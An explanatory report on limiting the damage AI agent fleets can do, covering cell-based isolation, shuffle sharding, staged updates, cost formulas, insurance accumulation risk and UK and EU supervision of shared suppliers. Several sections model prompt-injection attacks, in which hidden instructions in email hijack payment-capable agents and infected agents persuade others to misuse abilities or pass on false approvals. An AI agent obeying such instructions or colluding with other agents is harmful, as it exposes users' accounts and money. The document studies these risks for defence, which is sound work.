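AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023), a guide for engineers who design large services, defines a cell as a complete, independent copy of a service. Each cell serves a fixed share of the users and stores its data separately. The idea comes from ships, whose internal walls confine a leak to one compartment. A thin layer of software called the router sends each request to the right cell. If ten cells share the work equally and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected.

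A backup copy takes over the same users' work when the original fails, so it needs the same data and logins. An additional model run as a separate cell has its own users, who have to wait if it fails. AWS stresses that it did not design cells to take over from one another.

| Failure | Dividing into seven cells | Keeping a backup copy | Adding a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell's servers crash | One-seventh of people lose service | Service returns | Helps only if it runs on other servers |
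| A thief takes one cell's logins | One-seventh of people's access is exposed | No help, since the backup holds the same logins | No help |
| The underlying model has a flaw | No help | No help | Helps people who switch, if the second model lacks the flaw |

AWS advises dividing a service along the natural lines of its work, so that few tasks involve more than one cell. For office agents, those lines are usually departments. Suppose 40 of the firm's people make payments. If arrangement B places them and ten close colleagues on two agents, the agents that can make payments read material from 50 people. If the firm instead assigns people to the 40 agents at random, about 26 agents hold a payment login, and they read material from about 640 people. An attacker then has far more inboxes through which to reach an agent that can send money.

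Grouping people by department may also require more spare capacity in each cell than mixing departments would, because people in one department often have the same deadlines.

### Shuffle sharding

AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* describes how a request that triggers a bug can crash one server after another as the customer's software retries it on each. Ordinary cells confine the crashes to one cell, but every other customer in that cell still loses service.

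Shuffle sharding reduces the number of people who do. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains it with eight servers. If the operator divides them into four fixed pairs, a customer who crashes one pair takes a quarter of all customers down. With shuffle sharding, each customer instead gets a combination of two servers, like a hand dealt from a deck of cards. There are 8 × 7/2 = 28 possible pairs. If one customer's requests crash both of its servers, the effect on any other customer depends on how far their pairs overlap:

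| Servers in common | Pairs | Chance | Effect on the other customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 4% | Loses service |
| One | 12 | 43% | Keeps working if its software tries the other server |
| None | 15 | 54% | None |

(The earlier article gives 56 pairs because it counts each one twice.)

The chance of a complete overlap falls very quickly as the number of servers grows. Route 53, the AWS service that translates domain names into internet addresses, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. A million domains would form about 500 billion pairs, so even random assignment would produce, on average, less than one pair that shares all four servers. AWS also ensures that no two domains share more than two servers.

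Shuffle sharding is less suitable for agents that hold people's logins. Suppose each person in arrangement B can use two of the forty agents, so each agent serves 50 people. If one person's task crashes both agents, one or two other people lose both, compared with 49 if the firm had used fixed pairs. But if a hidden instruction in that person's email hijacks both agents, the attacker gets access to about 100 people's accounts, compared with 50 under fixed pairs. Switching to another agent restores service but doesn't make a stolen login safe again. The technique therefore fits components that hold no credentials, such as the servers that run the model. AWS accepts shuffle sharding inside a cell but not across cells, because cells are supposed to have nothing in common.

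### Updating one cell at a time

Staged updates divide a fleet by when each part receives a new version. AWS updates its cells in waves, starting with a canary cell. If monitoring shows a problem, engineers restore the old version there and stop the release.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the fault shows. Suppose the firm has seven cells and updates one each working day. A fault that affects one action in 100 would probably show within an hour, when only one-seventh of the people have the new version. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one action in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 actions on the new version, which it would reach on the fourth day, with four cells already updated.

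If the firm had updated everyone at once, it would have reached 30,000 actions on the second day. Either way, about three harmful actions would have happened by the 30,000th action. Staging doesn't reduce the number of actions needed to discover a rare fault, but it limits the damage while people react and leaves three cells on a working version.

Staging also delays repairs. If an update closes a security hole, the last of the seven cells stays vulnerable for six working days longer than the first. The firm therefore needs a faster route for urgent fixes, but a bad urgent fix can reach everyone. CrowdStrike's faulty file went out by such a route. Staging has to cover instructions, filters and tool settings too, since any of these can change what an agent does.

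### The price of dividing, and the best number of cells

If the firm divides an average load of R tasks equally among m cells, the square-root staffing rule gives each cell R/m + z√(R/m) agents, and the total is

number of agents = R + z√(mR)

With R = 30 and z = 2, one cell needs about 41 agents, four cells need 52 in total, and ten need 65. Rounding each cell up to whole agents raises the ten-cell total to 70.

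AWS notes that a service can be divided without adding machines, and gives the example of one that has 30 before and after. That can work if the service has spare capacity. But if the firm split 40 of its 41 agents into four cells of ten, about 31% of tasks would have to wait, up from 4%.

To find the best number of cells, let c be the yearly cost of an agent, f the number of failures per cell per year, and D the damage if the whole fleet fails. Suppose damage grows with the square of the share hit. A failure of one cell then costs D/m², and with m × f failures a year, the expected damage is fD/m. The firm wants to minimise

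c·z√(mR) + fD/m

Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = (2fD/(c·z√R))^(2/3)

With c = $20,000, f = 0.1 and D = $20 million, the answer is about seven.

| Cells | Agents, before rounding each cell up | Cost of spare agents | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | $0.22 million | $2.00 million | $2.22 million |
| 4 | 52 | $0.44 million | $0.50 million | $0.94 million |
| 7 | 59 | $0.58 million | $0.29 million | $0.87 million |
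| 10 | 65 | $0.69 million | $0.20 million | $0.89 million |
| 20 | 79 | $0.98 million | $0.10 million | $1.08 million |
| 40 | 99 | $1.39 million | $0.05 million | $1.44 million |

The first few divisions bring most of the benefit, and any number of cells from five to ten costs nearly the same. This helps because nobody knows f or D precisely. If D were $2 million, one cell and two cells would cost almost the same, so the firm could reasonably leave the fleet undivided.

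The best number of cells depends as much on the cost of an agent as on the damage a failure can do. For a firm that pays per token, an extra agent may cost only $2,000 a year in set-up, storage and licences, and the formula then gives about 32 cells. But each cell also needs monitoring, testing and its own updates. If these cost $50,000 per cell per year, the best number falls back to six. Firms with cheap agents should therefore look mainly at the cost of running another cell.

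If damage is proportional to the share hit, the expected damage is fD regardless of the number of cells, so the firm has no reason to divide unless it also cares about its worst years. AWS makes the same point about availability, since n cells have n times as many failures, each with 1/n of the impact. It argues that cells still improve availability because engineers can test a small cell at full load and repair it faster. This is plausible, but the guide gives no failure rates to support it.

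Prompt injection is an exception, because adding cells doesn't bring in more malicious emails. If f is the number of successful attacks on the whole fleet each year and each does D/m in damage, the expected annual damage is again fD/m. Dividing the fleet therefore lowers the average loss even when damage is proportional, and with the same numbers the best choice is still seven cells.

A common shock hits every cell, so dividing the fleet does not reduce its cost. If common shocks happen p times a year, they add pD to the total. Suppose half of the failures in the example are common shocks, so that f and p are both 0.05. The best number of cells falls to four, and the total is about $1.69 million. Dividing the fleet then saves 24% of the cost of an undivided fleet, compared with 61% when all failures stay inside one cell.

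### Cells that are separate only in name

The formula assumes that a failure in one cell can't reach the others, and few fleets fully meet that condition. AWS warns that dependencies between cells can quickly eliminate the benefit. It recommends that cells share no databases and encourages a separate cloud account for each.

Seven cells of agents could easily break this rule, for example by taking their logins from one store, loading the same instruction file, or running on a model that the provider updates for everyone on the same day. Letting idle agents in one cell take overflow from another would reduce the spare capacity needed, but those agents would need logins for the other cell's systems.

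Some sharing is unavoidable because every cell depends on the router. AWS calls the router a single point of failure, so engineers should keep it as simple as possible. In one design that AWS describes, the router keeps its list of users and cells in memory, so it can keep directing work if the system that manages the cells fails. For an agent fleet, the router should also hold no logins. Otherwise, someone who broke into it could enter every cell.

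Cells also limit attacks that spread from agent to agent, but they protect less as the attacker enters more of them. Nagaraj and Lee show that if an attack would reach a share S of an undivided fleet, m isolated cells cap its reach at S/m for each cell the attacker enters. With seven cells, an attack that would have reached 80% of the fleet reaches about 11% if the attacker enters one cell, and the full 80% if the attacker enters all seven.

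An attacker may be able to enter several cells at once without much effort. Suppose an attacker emails the same hidden instruction to all 1,000 people and it works on one agent task in 200. About five attempts would succeed, reaching an average of between three and four of the seven cells. The cap is therefore more dependable against an accident that starts in one place than against a mass email.

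The division into cells must also apply to the messages agents exchange. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish attacks that spread through shared logins and tools from those in which one agent persuades another. If each infected agent infects 0.8 others through tools and 0.4 through messages, neither route alone can sustain an attack, but together they can carry it to 31% of the fleet. This assumes that an agent infected by either route spreads the attack by both, which may not hold. If messages alone can sustain the attack, a firm that divides its logins and tools by department but lets every agent write to every other hasn't capped the spread.

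### Harm that nobody can undo

Some actions, such as publishing a secret or sending money abroad, are final. Nagaraj and Lee prove that in a large fleet, the loss from such actions has a floor that neither more agents nor more review can lower. The symbols are:

- L, the loss from one catastrophic action
- a₀, the chance that an agent takes such an action in an ordinary period
- a, the higher chance for an exposed agent during a common shock
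- g, the share of the fleet exposed to the shock
- r, the strength of prevention, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete)
- p and τ, the probability of a shock and the tail level, as in the common-shock theorem

If p is no larger than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall per agent tends to

L × a₀ + L × g × (a − a₀) × (1 − r) × p/(1 − τ)

Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values are a₀ = 1%, a = 50%, p = 3% and τ = 95%. With these values and a loss of $100,000, the floor is $30,400 per agent when the whole fleet is exposed and there is no prevention. Halving the exposed share lowers the floor to $15,700, as does prevention that is half effective. The formula does not include the number of agents or the amount of review.

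The number of cells doesn't appear in it either. If seven cells run on one model and receive an update on the same day, all of them are exposed to that update, so the floor stays at $30,400. If the firm updates the cells one at a time and stops after the first, only one-seventh of the fleet is exposed, and the floor falls to $5,200.

Removing an ability from an agent protects against failures involving that ability, whatever their cause. The firm could let its agents draft payments but have a separate system, with its own authorisation, send them. In the formula, even complete prevention leaves the ordinary risk, L × a₀, because r reduces only the extra risk from the shock. An agent that cannot send money should have neither risk.

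Limiting an ability to a few agents is less reliable if other agents can persuade them to misuse it or can pass on a false approval. Nagaraj and Lee treat this exposure as spreading from agent to agent. If 10% of agents are exposed at first and each exposes 0.5 others on average, the share rises to about 18%. If each exposes two others, it rises to 83%. They therefore also propose restricting which agents may send messages to which others.

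The claim that review doesn't help rests on the assumption that reviewers see the action only after it has happened. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation also shows no benefit from review, but it couldn't have shown one, because the same assumption is built in. They acknowledge that the assumption is a claim about how a particular system works, not a universal law, and that the system's designers must defend it.

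If review stops a share q of these actions in time, the unavoidable loss is multiplied by 1 − q. In Nagaraj and Lee's example of a single agent, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.6% of sessions. Without prevention, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is at least $29,700, while the firm's limit is $2,500. Review would have to stop about 92% of catastrophes to bring that minimum below the limit. In their simulation, where a typical catastrophe costs more than $50,000, that average was $148,000, and review would have to stop about 98%.

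A delay can make such rates possible by keeping the action reversible for a while. Suppose the firm holds every payment for eight working hours. In the earlier example, people noticed a fault in a busy shared agent after about seven working hours and needed one more to react, so they could still cancel every faulty payment. With a personal assistant, they noticed the same fault only after 167 hours, so they could cancel only about the last 5% of the faulty payments. Delays therefore work best for busy agents, because people notice their faults sooner.

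Requiring a person to confirm each action can also raise q, but only if the person looks carefully. Claude Code users approved nearly all permission requests, so a firm shouldn't assume that a confirmation step stops every bad action. It could reserve confirmation for the few actions that are expensive and can't be undone, which would leave people more time for each one. Some actions, such as a trade at today's price, lose their value if delayed, so the firm has to decide whether an agent should be able to take them at all.

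## Who pays when many users fail together

A firm deciding how many AI agents to divide its work among considers the damage it would bear itself. It has little reason to consider the damage to its customers, or the extra harm when its rivals and suppliers fail on the same day. Choices that are sensible for each firm can therefore leave everyone too exposed to one provider.

### The losses a firm leaves out

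Suppose the firm of 1,000 runs payroll for other companies, and its AI provider has a serious outage on a payday once every two years. A backup provider would prevent the resulting loss but cost $30,000 a year. The table uses invented amounts to compare an outage that stops only this firm with one that also stops its rivals, which use the same provider.

| | Only this firm stops | Its rivals stop too |
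|---|---|---|
| Firm's loss per outage | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Clients' loss per outage | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Firm's average yearly loss | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Average yearly loss, firm and clients together | $27,500 | $115,000 |

When only this firm stops, its clients can pay a rival for a rush job, and some never come back. When the rivals stop too, the firm keeps its clients because they have nowhere else to go, but the clients' employees get paid late. The backup would then save the firm and its clients nearly four times what it costs, yet the firm has less reason to buy it than when the firm stops alone.

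The clients might pay more for a payroll firm with a backup if they knew how many payroll firms used the same provider, but they probably don't know. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that a single firm can't see this kind of shared dependence from its own position or fix it with its own controls.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

Banks face a similar conflict. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) shows that a bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over more assets. But if many banks spread their money in the same way, the chance that several fail together can rise.

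A simple example has two banks and two assets. Each year, each asset has an 8% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 2% chance of becoming worthless, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses at least a quarter of its money.

If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, it fails whenever that asset falls. If both banks split their money equally between the two assets, a 40% fall in one asset costs them only 20%, so they survive. They fail only if an asset becomes worthless or both assets fall, which has a probability of (1 − 0.98²) + 0.08², or 4.6%.

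| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Each bank is safer if it splits its money, whatever the other does. Whether this is also better for society depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. If a single failure does 1 unit of damage and a double failure does C units, the average damage is 0.18 + 0.01C when the banks hold different assets and 0.046C when they hold the same mix. Holding the same mix is therefore better for society when C is below 5. If damage grew with the square of the number of failed banks, C would be 4, and the same mix would still be better.

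Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways from one another. The equivalent for AI is for some firms to use a less reliable provider, which means more ordinary failures. At the providers' published rates, two rival firms that both use ChatGPT are down together for about 32 hours a year. If one moves to Claude, which is down for about 53 hours a year, one firm or the other is down for about 85 hours in total, but both are down at once for only about 11 minutes, assuming independent failures.

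The move benefits society only if an hour with both firms down does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an hour with one down. That is plausible for payroll firms or pharmacies but not for most office work. The firm that moves would have 21 more hours of downtime, so it is unlikely to move voluntarily. A tested backup is better than either arrangement if the firms can afford one, because it reduces both kinds of downtime.

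### Why linked firms spend too little on prevention

Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result about firms whose failures spread to one another. In their model, each firm chooses how much of its own risk to remove, and the cost rises with the square of that amount. A break-in at one firm can spread to any firm linked to it, and from there to others, with strength t at each link.

With two firms, a break-in at the first can spread to the second and back again. Preventing it saves the first firm 1 + t² + t⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − t²), times the loss from one break-in. It also saves the second firm t/(1 − t²) times that loss, but the first firm ignores this second saving. The best level of prevention for both firms together is therefore (1 + t) times the level each chooses alone.

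The gap can be much larger when more firms are linked. The table applies the formula to groups in which every firm is linked to every other.

| Firms | Strength of each link, t | Prevention each firm chooses, compared with the best level for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 5% | 57% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |

These strengths are invented, and Nagaraj and Lee don't measure them either.

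In this model, each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. A promise by all ten firms to spend more would change nothing, because each would still save money by breaking it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a regulator has to cut the links or require a minimum level of prevention. They would base that minimum on how many other firms a failure could reach, so a small firm with many connections might have to do more than a large isolated one.

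The gap disappears when t is zero, so the theorem doesn't cover firms that merely share a provider. If a break-in at one payroll firm can't reach its rivals, that firm's prevention doesn't protect them. But the provider may spend too little on prevention. If a break-in there can pass to nine customers, each with a strength of 10%, the best level of prevention for all ten companies is 1.9 times what the provider would choose for itself. Its customers could pay it to do more, if they can check whether it has.

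### What a shared failure does to an insurer

Insurance can spread one firm's loss over many others, but it works badly when they all claim at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It collects $15 million in premiums and pays $10 million in claims in an average year. If the claims are independent, they total more than $19 million in fewer than one year in 200.

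Now suppose 800 of the customers depend on three AI providers, with about 267 on each, and half of each one's risk comes from its provider. Each provider has a 0.5% chance per year of a failure that triggers claims from all 267 of its customers. Claims still average $10 million a year, but about once every 67 years, a provider fails this way and the insurer owes about $270 million, or 18 years of premiums.

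The insurer could exclude provider failures from its policies. Its average claims would fall to $6 million and its worst years would disappear, but customers would lose $267 million in each provider failure. If it instead capped each of these claims at $100,000, it would pay about $27 million per failure and customers would bear the other nine-tenths of the loss.

The figure of 800 customers is based on Trout and colleagues, who write that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers. Elsewhere in the same study, they describe the 80% as a share of the market for company access to models through APIs. An insurer would need the share among its own customers, which could be quite different.

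Trout and colleagues list six sources of accumulation risk. They call the first three in the table single points of failure.

| Source | How it could cause many claims |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies | A regional outage stops agents at many customers |
| Application developers and tools | A bug reaches every customer of a popular product |
| Model providers | A flaw in a model, or its sudden withdrawal, affects every application built on it |
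| Weaknesses common to the technology | One attack works on many providers' models |
| Changes in the law | One court ruling makes many customers liable |
| Interactions between agents | Agents amplify one another's errors |

They also say that a failure at one provider might not reach everyone, because each provider runs several families of models and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. They give no figure for the backups, but if half of the 267 customers could switch in time, the insurer's loss from an outage would halve.

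### Low limits and exclusions

Most insurance coverage for AI agents is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from policies that don't mention AI, such as general liability and cyber policies. Insurers have not priced that risk and often don't know how large it is.

Insurers have started to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for US insurers, has allowed them to do this since January 2026. A few insurers sell dedicated AI policies, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much cover.

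They nevertheless recommend that insurers exclude failures of model providers from coverage for now. Even this exclusion is hard to apply, because without detailed logs nobody can tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss.

Excluding provider failures from coverage also removes a useful incentive to avoid the most common provider. An insurer that covered these failures would have a reason to charge a customer more for using the provider that most of its other customers used. The payroll firm would then pay for part of the shared risk, and it might choose a different provider.

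Insurers would need better models of the worst years to offer more cover. Trout and colleagues call for scenarios that estimate the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, and for maps showing how many agents rely on the same providers, clouds and tools. They write that nobody tracks this reliance systematically. They also want tests of how groups of agents fail together, and circuit breakers that could slow or isolate many agents at once.

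Private insurers can cover only so much. Trout and colleagues expect that they could cover catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty, and that governments would have to pay most of the cost of the largest ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which halted large construction projects until governments intervened.

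Several of the authors would benefit from a larger insurance market. Three, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the AI standards that the study compares, and others work for insurers and brokers. So their prediction that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 deserves some scepticism. Their account of low limits and exclusions is more credible, since it describes a weakness in their own industry.

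### Supervising shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising suppliers that many firms share. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee it jointly. The reason, according to the FCA's chief executive, is that one supplier may serve thousands of firms and its failure "can reverberate across the financial system" (quoted in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

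The rules took effect in January 2025, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The first designations came only on 13 July 2026 and covered Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

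The nine include Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Oversight covers only specific services that the financial system depends on, so it doesn't automatically extend to Google's and Microsoft's AI models.

Designated suppliers must follow resilience rules for those services, according to the law firm Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. Their duties include resilience tests, regular self-assessments and reporting (Tech Monitor). The regulators can also demand information and conduct investigations (HM Treasury, 2024). Where necessary, they can impose requirements on particular suppliers, according to w.media's *UK strengthens oversight of major cloud providers to protect financial sector data* (2026).

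The FCA also wants suppliers to share information promptly with the firms that use them. That could have helped in September 2026, when SpaceXAI didn't say which partners its outage had affected.

The EU has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). European regulators published their first list of 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, but no specialist AI developer.

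Both lists have gaps. A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* reports that providers outside the EU list were involved in some of the most disruptive recent incidents at banks and brokers. CrowdStrike isn't on Britain's list of nine, despite its 2024 outage.

Banks have their own duties even when their AI provider isn't on a list. Shelby explains that DORA treats an AI system supporting a financial service as information technology, so the bank must test it and report incidents. But the usual measure of disruption is how long a service is down. A model that keeps answering on time while its answers get worse wouldn't count as disrupted by that measure, so these rules are better suited to outages than to misalignment.

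Supervision can make a shared supplier fail less often, but it doesn't reduce the number of firms that fail when the supplier does. If supervision halved each provider's chance of failure in the insurance example, average claims from provider failures would fall from $4 million to $2 million a year, but a single failure would still cost about $270 million. Nagaraj and Lee argue that regulators also have to limit shared dependence on any one model before anything goes wrong. The British powers described here don't include a limit on how many banks may use one supplier.

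### Whether designation favours large suppliers

Designation might also make concentration worse, because a cautious bank may prefer a supplier that the Bank of England oversees to a smaller rival that nobody oversees.

The cost of compliance, however, favors new competitors, because only designated suppliers have to meet these rules and the government expects their number to stay small. The regime has been active for less than five months, which is too short to show whether banks have changed suppliers because of it.

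### Contracts and liability as an alternative

If suppliers had to pay for the damage they caused, regulators might not need special rules. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if liability made each firm pay for every loss it passed on to others, the firm would count those losses as its own and choose the level of prevention that was best for the group.

In practice, it's hard to decide who should pay. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is divided along the supply chain. The developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers may not know those weaknesses. Companies in between adapt the model and are often smaller than the developer. Reed and colleagues propose that the regulated firm remain primarily responsible and that suppliers share responsibility according to what they knew, controlled and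 could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

Contracts also don't protect everyone a failure harms. The payroll firm can negotiate compensation from its provider, but its clients' employees have no contract with the provider and may not know it exists. They could go to court, but a ruling in their favor could also make hundreds of other firms liable on the same day. Trout and colleagues list this among the accumulation risks.

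A supplier can't pay more than it has. If a start-up with $20 million in assets and insurance causes $270 million in losses, its customers recover about seven cents on the dollar. The start-up also has no financial reason to prevent the other $250 million of damage, because it would be bankrupt either way.
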